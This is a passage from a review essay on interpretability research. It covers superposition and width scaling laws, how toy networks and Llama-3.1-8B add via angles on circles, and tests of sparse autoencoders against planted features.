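where L₀ covers everything that doesn't depend on size, including the unpredictability of language itself. The best fit was α = 0.91 ± 0.04. They also made an indirect estimate for Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling. Published results show that Chinchilla's loss falls as the number of parameters to the power 0.35, and the number of parameters grows as the width to the power 2.52. Multiplying the two gives 0.88 ± 0.06.

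Both exponents are about two margins of error below 1, so the match is close but not exact. It is still informative, because weak superposition would predict an exponent near zero for these token frequencies. But superposition isn't the only theory that predicts an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues mention an older toy model in which loss also falls as 1/m, because many parts of the network do the same job and their random errors average out. They think this model applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need.

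Shi and colleagues object that these measurements support an interpretation of the language-model head but don't identify what causes the loss to fall across the whole network. Liu and colleagues didn't measure the intermediate layers, where researchers found features such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The head is also where superposition is least surprising. It has a row for each of 50,000 or more tokens in m dimensions, where m is at most a few thousand, so the average squared overlap between rows must be at least about 1/m. The measurements mainly show that the rows don't overlap much more than they have to.

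Depth is another complication. Wider language models usually have more layers too, and the toy model has no layers to add. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exponent near 1 would require the error from processing in the layers to fall about as fast as the error from interference. In a follow-up, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, give depth a separate term:

L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

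Here τ is training time, with each step weighted by its learning rate, and ℓ is the number of layers. They attribute the first term to the softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, and the third to layers that average out one another's errors.

The formula fits three model families well, but only Chinchilla provides much evidence about width. The Pythia models cover too small a range of sizes to show the effects of width and depth conclusively. In the third family, Farseer, width and depth grow in exact proportion, so nobody can separate their effects. The main fits also set the exponents in advance and adjust only the coefficients, though Liu and Gore report that letting the exponents vary works well too. When a developer divides computing power optimally, the formula splits the avoidable loss among training time, width and depth in the ratio 3:2:1. On this account, superposition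 explains about a third of the loss that a larger or longer-trained model could remove.

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, point out that a toy model with a single bottleneck doesn't directly describe a deep network. For 152 combinations of width and depth, in models with 0.3 to 50 million parameters, they measured how strongly the whole network's output responds to small changes in its input and how much those responses overlap. Among models of the same size, those with weaker and less overlapping responses tended to have lower loss, with a correlation of at least 0.95 at every size from 10 million parameters up. The correlation was slightly negative at 1 million and 1.6 million parameters.

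This is closer to the whole-network evidence that Shi and colleagues want, but the measure doesn't count features, and the correlation doesn't show that interference between features causes the loss. Even the largest of these models is smaller than GPT-2 Small. A better test would be to vary the width of a language model while keeping its depth fixed, measure interference in the middle layers, and check whether the interference predicts the change in loss.

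A related prediction about training time seems to hold less well. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy network that had to learn through a fixed, random compression of its input. Its loss fell roughly as 1/t, where t is training time, for a wide range of data. Without the compression, the loss could fall as slowly as 1/t^0.09. The paper didn't test the prediction on language models, but the fits by Liu and Gore give an exponent of one third, not 1. The loss function may explain the difference, because the toy network minimised squared error and had no softmax. The prediction about width seems to hold despite the different loss function, since Liu and colleagues calculate that small overlaps contribute to a language model's loss in proportion to their squares, much as they do in the toy model.

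The exponent for width in large models approximately matches the toy model's prediction, and the proposed mechanism is plausible but unproven. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence about where features lie, because random directions give almost the same exponent as the best possible arrangement. The prediction works because it depends so little on the arrangement, and Mendel finds superposition inadequate as a theory of geometry for much the same reason.

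### Adding on a clock

The best-known mechanism found in a toy model is for modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The model soon memorised those pairs, but learned to answer the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

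The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. A 12-hour clock shows how this works for 8 + 6. Each hour is 30°, so 8 becomes 240° and 6 becomes 180°. The network doesn't store the angles themselves, only their cosines and sines, which are −0.5 and −0.87 for 240° and −1 and 0 for 180°. It combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

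sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. Here 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1. The network picks 2, the highest-scoring candidate, without ever producing the number 14.

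With 113 numbers on a single circle, neighbouring answers would be only about 3° apart and would get almost identical scores. The network therefore uses several circles, and adding 1 to the sum moves a different distance round each. The main network used five, on which adding 1 moves 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps of 1/113 of a turn. The right answer gets the highest score on every circle, while the score of any other answer varies from circle to circle. If the circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 in total and its immediate neighbours about −2.

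Nanda and colleagues had strong evidence for this account. A formula with just these five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

Small networks don't all learn modular addition the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier results in which changing the training settings led networks to learn different circuits for the task. Simple networks without attention also used far more frequencies than transformers did. Because of these differences, predictions from toy models about large models were uncertain from the start.

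Some of the apparent disagreement comes from how researchers analyze the networks. Networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that they multiply by adding exponents, as people once did with tables of logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent instead of by size, they could see that the networks used only a few frequencies, and the algorithm became clear. The mechanism had transferred from one toy task to another, but the usual method of analysis had hidden it.

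### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by first computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. Language models also arrange months in a circle, so it was natural to guess that they would rotate that circle instead.

The model answered questions about months, weekdays and hours, along with ordinary sums such as "6+8=". When the answer was at most one full cycle ahead, it was right on 82% of questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours. Most of its errors were on questions where the answer wrapped round, such as two months after December. It was surprisingly bad at explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 and 24.

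The researchers then looked for small parts of activation space that hold the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. They tested each candidate by "patching": they copied that part of the activations from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed as expected. At the end of the prompt, both inputs were present just before the block of neurons in layer 18. After that block, patching the starting month mostly stopped working, and patching the answer started to work. The same change occurred at layer 18 for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

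If the model uses ordinary addition for months, the results of addition problems and month questions should be interchangeable. The researchers patched the result of "6+8=" into questions about months, expecting the model to answer February. Such patches worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without patching. They worked at least 40% of the time on all three calendar and clock tasks.

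Patching in the other direction is a better test of the rotation hypothesis. When the researchers patched the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. A network that rotated a 12-month circle would have held only February, or 2. The model also distinguished sums of 3 and 15, although both correspond to March. Across the questions about months, the model gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, if one counts answers like 114 in place of 14. The patch never made a month more likely as the answer.

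The experiment also helped explain the model's mistakes. Llama can often add correctly and then fail to work out which month the total refers to. For example, it gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but patching its result into an ordinary sum can reveal the correct total of 30. Across the month questions that Llama got wrong, the correct total appeared in 63% of patches.

Llama's method of addition still resembles the toy model's. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama represents the total on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These periods suit decimal numbers, whereas periods of 12 and 7 would suit months and weekdays. The table shows how four of the circles represent 6 + 8.

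| Period | Angle for 6 | Angle for 8 | Angle for the total | Totals up to 20 that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4, 14 |
| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 14 |

The researchers tested whether the model uses these circles by fitting probes for them on ordinary sums, then using the probes to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. The steering moved answers towards the intended totals, but only when the researchers made the change ten times stronger than the natural signal. The circles therefore affect the answer, though they may not control it alone.

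In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, do most of the adding. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons divide into groups, one for each period, and the outputs of each group add up to an arrow that points to the total on that group's circle. Two neurons track whether the total is odd or even. Without them, the model gave more probability to numbers next to the right answer.

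Many of these neurons resemble those in the toy model. Most neurons in the modular-addition network respond to a single frequency and combine the two inputs roughly by multiplying sines and cosines. For at least months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of Llama's 28 neurons receive one input through one set of weights and the other through a second set, then multiply the results. This is a convenient way to calculate the products in the trigonometric identities.

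The calendar circle seems to play no part in the addition. It is present at the word for the month, but at the end of the prompt researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. This is compatible with the experiments in which Engels and colleagues changed a model's answers by moving the point for a day or a month, because the model could use the circle to identify the month in the prompt and then convert that month to a number.

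Both networks add by combining angles on several circles, so part of the mechanism transferred. The period didn't transfer, and the large model doesn't calculate with its circle of months. Because that circle matched the shape found in the toy model, it suggested the wrong mechanism and made the toy model look like a better guide than it was.

The likely reason is that the toy network had only one task. Llama uses ordinary addition for many purposes, and its training text probably contains far more decimal sums than questions about months, so using the same neurons for both takes fewer neurons. A toy network trained mostly on ordinary sums, with a few questions about months, might have learned to share neurons in the same way.

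Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, with eight billion parameters, and only questions that involve adding. They haven't explained how the model converts 14 to February. Larger models may make this conversion more reliably, and could use a different method.

### Weight decay in two toy models

Toy models can also seem to contradict each other. Weight decay reduced superposition in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, but in the bag-of-words network it encouraged linear superposition, where related words share dimensions. A developer would draw opposite conclusions from the two papers about what weight decay does to a language model.

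Much of the conflict comes from the data. Liu and colleagues used independent features, so one feature's presence doesn't help predict another's. Suppose ten such features share one dimension, each with a weight of 0.32 (1/√10). If one is present at strength 1, all ten get readings of only 0.1. The network can't use these readings to identify which feature is present, so these short directions are useless.

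If the ten features are instead words that always occur together, the other nine supply the missing 0.9, and the same short directions work perfectly. Prieto and colleagues show more generally that the other words supply whatever part of the reading a short direction leaves out, if the patterns of co-occurrence fit exactly into the available dimensions. Weight decay favours short directions, so it can help when features are correlated, but it leads the network to drop rare features when they are independent.

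The papers also define superposition differently, so in practice a network could have plenty of it by one definition and hardly any by the other. Liu and colleagues count a feature as represented if its direction is longer than ½, whereas Prieto and colleagues ask whether a decoder can recover it. In the ten-word example, the first measure would count no features and the second would count all ten. When 10,000 words share 200 dimensions in the way that weight decay favours, the average squared length is 0.02, or a length of about 0.14, which is well below the ½ threshold.

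The range of weight decay differs too. Liu and colleagues got their strongest superposition with negative weight decay, which lengthens short directions. Prieto and colleagues compared ordinary weight decay with none. Some of the contrast is therefore between lengthening directions and shrinking them, which the bag-of-words experiments didn't test.

Language models don't follow the first toy model in this respect. Developers commonly train them with ordinary weight decay, yet Liu and colleagues find strong superposition in the models' heads. They suggest that the softmax may be responsible, because training with it favors keeping even an unimportant token's vector away from zero, so that the token gets a low score when it is wrong. Another possibility is that language models are wide enough, relative to their vocabularies, to keep most overlaps small. The researchers haven't tested either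 explanation. Their toy model correctly predicts how loss depends on width once superposition is strong, but not which training settings make it strong.

Weight decay has yet another effect in the modular-addition network, where it removes the parts that memorise examples. The network didn't grok without weight decay or a similar penalty. The effect of a training setting evidently depends on the task and the data, so a result about weight decay from one toy model may not hold in a language model and needs to be tested there.

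### Why some predictions transferred

The prediction about width held because it needs few assumptions: there are many more features than dimensions, their directions have similar lengths and spread out fairly evenly, and their frequencies don't fall too steeply. Liu and colleagues had also varied the frequencies and the number of features present, and the exponent had barely changed. Language models differ from the toy model in many other ways, but most don't affect the argument.

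The predictions that failed depended on choices fixed in the toy model's design. The modular addition prediction depended on training with a single task and a single period. The weight decay prediction probably depended on the loss function, and possibly on the features being independent. Researchers could have discovered some of this without a large model by adding ordinary sums to the training data or replacing squared error with a softmax. Such tests take little compute and show which results are fragile, but they only cover the assumptions that researchers think to vary.

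The method of adding angles appeared in both the toy network and Llama because angles are a convenient way for a network to add, whatever the period. The toy model was useful for identifying a method that large models can use, but not for predicting when they use it, which depends on what else they have learned.

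## Can toy models test the tools used on large ones?

A toy model can be useful for testing research tools even if its predictions fail in large models. Much of what researchers believe about feature geometry in language models comes from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers often judge a dictionary by how well it rebuilds the activations. This is weak evidence that it has found those features, because very different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations, just as one step east plus one step north leads to the same place as a single longer step north-east.

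In a planted-feature test, researchers choose the feature directions and generate activations from them. They train an autoencoder on the activations alone, then compare its dictionary with the directions they planted.

### Learning combinations instead of features

The sparsity penalty can favor a dictionary with the wrong features. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1. A dictionary with one entry for each feature uses a total strength of 2, and the penalty is proportional to that total. An entry pointing halfway between A and B rebuilds the same activation with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. If A and B usually occur together, the combined entry incurs a smaller penalty.

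Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this in almost the smallest case possible. Their inputs had four features, which we can call red, blue, circle and square, and every input had one colour and one shape. The 2022 toy network, with two dimensions, put the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. Autoencoders trained on its activations mostly learned the four diagonals, which are combinations such as "red circle". Changing the learning rate or the strength of the sparsity penalty didn't reliably fix this, and neither did an extra penalty on similar entries.

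More surprisingly, the autoencoders learned the diagonals even when the strengths of colour and shape varied independently. If each strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a dictionary of true features uses an average total strength of 1. The diagonal dictionary also rebuilds every point exactly, but its total is √2 times the larger of the two strengths, which averages 0.94, so its penalty is about 6% lower.

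One reply is that the data may not single out a correct set of directions. This is right when colour and shape always have equal strengths, because every activation then lies on a diagonal and the data doesn't identify the original axes. Anders accepted this criticism. The reply is weaker when the strengths are independent, because the activations then fill a square whose sides are parallel to the original axes, and a method designed to look for independent quantities could find those axes.

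The reply fails for a third version, in which three quarters of the inputs had only a colour or only a shape. Those activations lie on the axes, and the true features have the lower average penalty, about 0.63 against 0.77. The autoencoders found the true features more often, but still not reliably. Apparently, they can fail because training misses the solution with the lower penalty, as well as because the penalty favours the wrong features. Autoencoders with so few parameters may get stuck unusually easily, though, so this result is weak evidence about how often large dictionaries get stuck.

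### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They planted 3,200 features in random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 present in each activation. The autoencoders had 3,200 entries and used about 20 at a time, so their settings matched the data.

The four designs compared differ mainly in how they keep most entries inactive. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries on every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch of inputs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. Matryoshka trains a series of nested dictionaries, so the first entries must reconstruct the input reasonably well without the rest.

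When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK found 99.9% of them. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of inputs and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of which were common.

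The test was close to the limit of how many features a network can represent. The network had 100 dimensions, and the rough formula from Guo and colleagues puts the number needed at about 20·log(3,200/20), or 102. But TopK's near-perfect score shows that the equally common features were recoverable, so the data doesn't explain why the other designs missed them. It is less clear how many of the rarest features any method could have found.

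### Random dictionaries on real activations

The same researchers then trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma 2 2B and compared them with deliberately handicapped versions. One kept its dictionary directions fixed at random values and learned only when to use them. Another fixed the random weights that determine which inputs activate each entry, apart from a threshold. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction move, but only while its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. These are the results for BatchTopK:

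| Version | Variance explained | Probing with one entry | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random activation weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing measures how well a single entry can identify a concept such as sentiment, where guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing entries can make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, but still give French as the language spoken there. The researchers also had one AI model describe entries and another use the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. These predictions were 90% accurate for the trained version and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

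Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders. No single baseline comes close on every measure. Across two models and several layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance and in about two thirds of the comparisons for probing and editing.

The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37°. If it turns that far towards a feature that was at right angles to it, their similarity rises to 0.6, whereas unrelated directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. An entry can therefore become much more similar to a feature without matching it fully.

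The version with random directions is better evidence. Its entries could learn which texts to respond to, and they worked nearly as well for probing as fully trained ones. An entry can evidently identify a concept well even if its direction is arbitrary, so a good probing score can't support a claim about where features lie. Clusters of related entries support such claims better, because directions fixed at random would not form them.

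TopK's advantage seemed to disappear on Gemma, where its weakened versions were again competitive. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's success on planted features was an artefact of the simple data. But if these scores don't measure whether a dictionary has found the right features, they also can't show that TopK failed to find them in Gemma.

### When does a failure count?

Planted-feature tests are more informative when a tool fails, because most tools pass an easy test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good tool passes an easy test 95% of the time and a poor one 70% of the time. Someone who starts out undecided should be about 58% confident that a tool is good if it passes and only 14% confident if it fails.

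In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) make this argument for their collection of planted features. They call it a "lower-bound test" because its activations are sums of feature directions, just as autoencoders assume. The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and its features are more realistic than those in earlier tests. Some are much rarer than others, many are correlated, and some can occur only when a broader feature does, as "golden retriever" requires "dog".

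No design recovered the features perfectly. The Matching Pursuit design, which chooses entries one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, was good at reconstruction but poor at finding features. It shows the same pattern on language models, which is some evidence that the benchmark resembles them in relevant ways.

A useful tool can also fail an unrealistic test. Korznikov and colleagues say that adding correlations to their independent features would only make the test harder. That isn't obvious, because correlations can also help. In the bag-of-words network, related words improved one another's readings. A tool also doesn't have to recover every feature to be useful. Nanda's team found autoencoders good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, and an entry for "red circle" might suggest them just as well as separate entries for "red" and "circle"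 would.

A failure may also come from the training settings rather than the design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka was the best of five designs at recovering the features in their benchmark. When Korznikov and colleagues used the same benchmark with their own settings, it came last of four. The studies measured recovery slightly differently, and only one included TopK, but both tested BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which ranked below Matryoshka in the first study and above it in the second. Before giving up on a design, researchers should check whether someone who knows how to train it gets the same result.

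A tool's failure is therefore the strongest evidence against it when the data satisfy its assumptions, the researchers have tuned it properly, and another method shows that the task is possible. The first planted test from Korznikov and colleagues meets the first and third conditions well, but it is uncertain whether they tuned the tool properly.

Researchers can use the same approach to test the scores used to compare autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 autoencoders trained on the SynthSAEBench data with three damaged ones and a perfect one built from the true directions. If a score doesn't rank the perfect autoencoder above the damaged ones, researchers shouldn't use it to choose between autoencoders for a language model.

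SynthSAEBench starts with random directions and then pushes them further apart, so a direction standing for "golden retriever" would be no closer to "dog" than to any other feature. Its features occur together in realistic patterns, but their directions are arranged in the way Mendel argues is wrong for language models. A dictionary could score perfectly on this benchmark and still split a circle representing the months into meaningless pieces.

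### Each design assumes a geometry

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, studied what happens when concepts have other shapes, starting from the region of activation space in which an entry is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so an entry can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. TopK's regions are more flexible and depend mostly on angle, but it uses the same number of entries for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

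To test the first assumption, they made clusters of points in a plane, one for each concept, at different distances from the centre. A straight line can separate an outer cluster from the rest, but not one that others surround. They used the F1 score to measure how well the best entries picked out each cluster. The score is 1 when an entry is active on all of a concept's points and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on an outer cluster and at most 0.5 on an inner one.

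Another test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space. The clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 directions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when it could use more active entries than the cluster had dimensions. A setting large enough for the 126-dimensional cluster would be wasteful for the 6-dimensional one. The other designs adjusted the number of active entries to each cluster.

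Hindupur and colleagues built an alternative called SpaDE to handle both problems. Each entry has a landmark, which is a point in activation space, and the entries whose landmarks are closest to the input get the highest strengths. A function called sparsemax computes these strengths by subtracting each scaled squared distance from a common amount and setting negative results to zero. The common amount is chosen so that the strengths add up to 1. With the scale set to 1, squared distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 2 give strengths of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The number of active entries can vary between inputs, and an entry can respond to a small region on any side of the centre.

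SpaDE scored 1 on both the inner and outer clusters. It also had the most specific entries on a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and on an image model. On the image model, its best entries identified four of ten classes perfectly.

Those tests nearly all concerned concepts that exclude one another, such as a word's part of speech or the class of a photograph, and Hindupur and colleagues listed this as a limitation. It mattered when Bhalla and colleagues, who include two of SpaDE's inventors, trained SpaDE on Llama-3.1-8B. It explained only about 62% of the variance, compared with 84% or more for the standard designs. They also proved that landmarks can't separate concepts that add together. If every activation is the sum of a colour and a shape, the landmarks end up near whole combinations such as "red circle", and none lies near "red" alone. With ten colours and ten shapes,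 SpaDE might need a hundred landmarks where an ordinary dictionary could use twenty directions.

SpaDE shows why success on an easy test is weak evidence that a tool works. Its tests included the difficulty it was designed for and left out superposition, which ordinary autoencoders were designed for. The ReLU autoencoder's failure on the inner cluster matters only as much as such concepts matter in language models, because the cluster violates the assumption behind the tool. An autoencoder may never need to draw a boundary around a concept that adds to others along its own direction.

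### How curves use up a dictionary

If a language model represents quantities along curves, a larger dictionary might spend its extra entries on dividing those curves more finely instead of finding new features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a budgeting problem. An autoencoder with N entries gives nᵢ of them to feature i, and training tries to minimise

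p₁·L₁(n₁) + p₂·L₂(n₂) + …

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss on that feature when it has nᵢ entries. A feature that is simply present or absent needs one entry, and a second brings no benefit. The best use of the budget is then to cover the N most common features. On a curve, each additional entry may keep reducing the loss a little. If the curve is common enough, that small gain outweighs the benefit of finding a rare new feature.

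Suppose that pᵢ, the frequency of the i-th most common feature, is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), so a larger α means that features become rare faster. Suppose also that the loss on every feature falls as 1/n^β, where n is the number of dictionary entries devoted to it. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's size, N. If β is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds about five times as many features. Even when only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary with 100 million entries found just 3 million features in one simulation.

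Michaud and colleagues looked for this behaviour by training autoencoders on one artificial shape at a time. On the surface of a sphere in six to eight dimensions, where the feature always has the same strength, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 entries. But when the strength varied, so that the points filled a thick shell, the loss stopped falling at about two entries per dimension. Features in language models vary in strength, as with the cone-like weekday representations that Engels and colleagues found, so the problem may be rare in practice.

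The researchers leave the question open because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes. They estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often dictionary entries are active in Gemma 2 2B. The slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, don't seem to support this estimate, because their formula gives a slope of −(1 + α), which would make α negative. A negative α would favour the harmless case. They also looked for large groups of nearly identical directions in Gemma's dictionaries and found few, though an image model had more.

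Claude 3.5 Haiku's character-count curve offers another hint. The curve has six dimensions, so two dictionary entries for each would make twelve. Gurnee and colleagues found ten, in a dictionary of ten million entries. One curve can't settle the matter, but there is no sign here that millions of entries represent the same curve.

### Finding the pieces of a curve

Bhalla and colleagues planted 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a space of 128 dimensions. Each activation was the sum of points from four of these shapes. Ideally, a TopK dictionary would "capture" each shape, meaning that one small group of entries would span the shape's dimensions and be used for every point on it. The dictionaries came close to this only at intermediate levels of sparsity. With too few active entries, they used different entries for different parts of a shape ("shattering"),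 and with too many, they spread a shape across a large, partly redundant set ("dilution").

They then examined Llama-3.1-8B, using colours, temperatures, ages, years and other quantities whose values they could control. Standard dictionaries of all five designs were in the diluted state. Adding entries kept improving the reconstruction of a curve well after the entries outnumbered the curve's dimensions. Among the entries for years, some followed the last digit and so were active once every ten years, while others followed the decade. A reader could not infer from either kind that the model has a curve for years.

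The planted shapes also helped the researchers develop a way to group the entries that represent the same shape. Engels and colleagues had grouped entries with similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used an Ising model, a tool from physics that estimates how strongly two entries promote or suppress each other, after accounting for how often each is active and for indirect links through other entries. Entries that span a shape together tend to be active at the same time, while entries for different parts of it tend to exclude one another. Both patterns are evidence that entries belong to the same shape. On the planted data, the groups matched the true shapes.

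After working on a case where the answer was known, the method also gave plausible results on Llama, where it wasn't. For colours, days and temperatures, it separated the three main entries for each concept much more clearly than similarity of direction did, though this test covered only nine entries. It also found a previously unlabelled curve that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The researchers warn that the method becomes unreliable when an entry belongs to several curves.

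### Circuits with a known answer

In all these tests, the answer key lists what a network represents. In the essay for Apollo Research, Mendel proposes checking autoencoders against networks trained on Boolean circuits. The answer key would then also include what the network does with its features, including which relations between them it uses.

A single AND is easy to build. If x and y are each 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only when both are 1. The problem is harder when a network has to calculate more ANDs than it has neurons. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, but if few inputs are on at once, each neuron can help calculate many ANDs, much as features can share dimensions.

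Theorists have shown how much features can share neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that one layer can approximate any sufficiently sparse Boolean circuit of width m with roughly √m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) studies how a network can implement a given set of logical relations between overlapping features. These results are constructions, so a trained network might work differently.

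*Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy model trained to calculate every pairwise AND, in which each neuron responded to many inputs and each output combined many neurons. When the first layer was fixed at random weights, the trained readout followed a similar pattern. Training the first layer improved the loss only by a constant factor, and according to the paper, such a tidy pattern is unlikely outside toy models. These results are a problem for Mendel's test. If nearly random directions are enough to calculate the ANDs, the arrangement of features may reveal little about which circuit the network implements, and a tool would have to examine the readout too.

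*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) instead reads Boolean features and their codes in trained networks, but leaves open how far large production networks use such codes. The closest match to the proposal is *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), which explains how a trained network applies a ReLU separately to each of its inputs. Each input uses a small set of neurons, and these sets overlap, much as the 2024 theory had suggested for ANDs.

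This network calculates with continuous values, whereas Mendel had the Boolean case in mind. The researchers plan to use it first to test parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler parts instead of splitting its activations into features. They could test a sparse autoencoder the same way. They don't yet know whether they could still work out the answer by hand for a network with several layers.

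## What must theory settle that experiments alone cannot?

A planted-feature test works because the experimenter has already decided what the features are. In a language model, researchers have to say what counts as a feature, how many a layer could hold, and whether activations are the right place to look. More measurements won't settle these questions, because people who answer them differently will also interpret the measurements differently.

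### Does a good dictionary mean the features are sparse?

In an essay for Apollo Research, Mendel imagines a space of sentences where distance is difference in meaning. A sparse autoencoder could score well on this space by finding clusters that are only a by-product of meaning. Mendel therefore asks whether anyone can construct a space in which autoencoders reconstruct every activation perfectly, but which is best described in some other way. Answering this question does not require a language model.

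In the easiest case, the activations lie on a circle and the dictionary has n directions spaced evenly around it. Every point is an exact weighted sum of at most two neighbouring directions, so the reconstruction is perfect whether n is 12 or 1,000. The usual training penalty is slightly lower for the larger dictionary, because the weights halfway between two directions add up to 1.035 when n is 12 and almost exactly 1 when n is 1,000. Neither 12 nor 1,000 is the right number of directions, and a single angle describes every point.

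Someone who believes in sparse features can accept the circle by allowing features to be curved. In *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith describes a different kind of case, where a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six dictionary entries are enough, but a larger dictionary may learn nine, one for each combination, like the "red circle" entries in the planted-feature tests.

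The gap widens quickly with more attributes. Four attributes with ten values each need 40 entries, or 10,000 if every combination gets its own. Both dictionaries take 13.3 bits to describe an input, because picking one entry out of 10,000 takes as much information as picking one value out of ten four times. The larger dictionary looks sparser because it uses one entry per input instead of four. The smaller one can also rebuild a combination that was missing from its training data, which the larger one usually can't. Testing on held-out combinations therefore seems better than counting active entries.

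The known theorems assume that sparse features exist, so they don't rule out Mendel's semantic space. Shi and colleagues review several of these theorems. One guarantees that a variant of the sparse autoencoder recovers the features if the activations were generated in a specified way. Another shows that the best solutions for ordinary autoencoders match the true features only under strict conditions on sparsity. Good sparse reconstruction doesn't imply that the features are sparse and one-dimensional, and the circle is a counterexample.

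Real dictionaries also fall well short of perfect reconstruction. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that the usual scores hide this. Researchers insert the reconstructed activations into the model and report how much its loss rises, but a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. A dictionary that captured only a tenth of a model's features might raise the loss by a fraction of a unit. Mendel's question therefore has a harder version, which is what structures become possible when the reconstruction is good but imperfect. I know of no theorem that answers it for dictionaries of the quality researchers have.

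### What counts as one feature?

How we describe a network's representation of the time of year depends on how we define a feature. If a feature is a direction, there are twelve features, one for each month, and their circular order needs a separate explanation.

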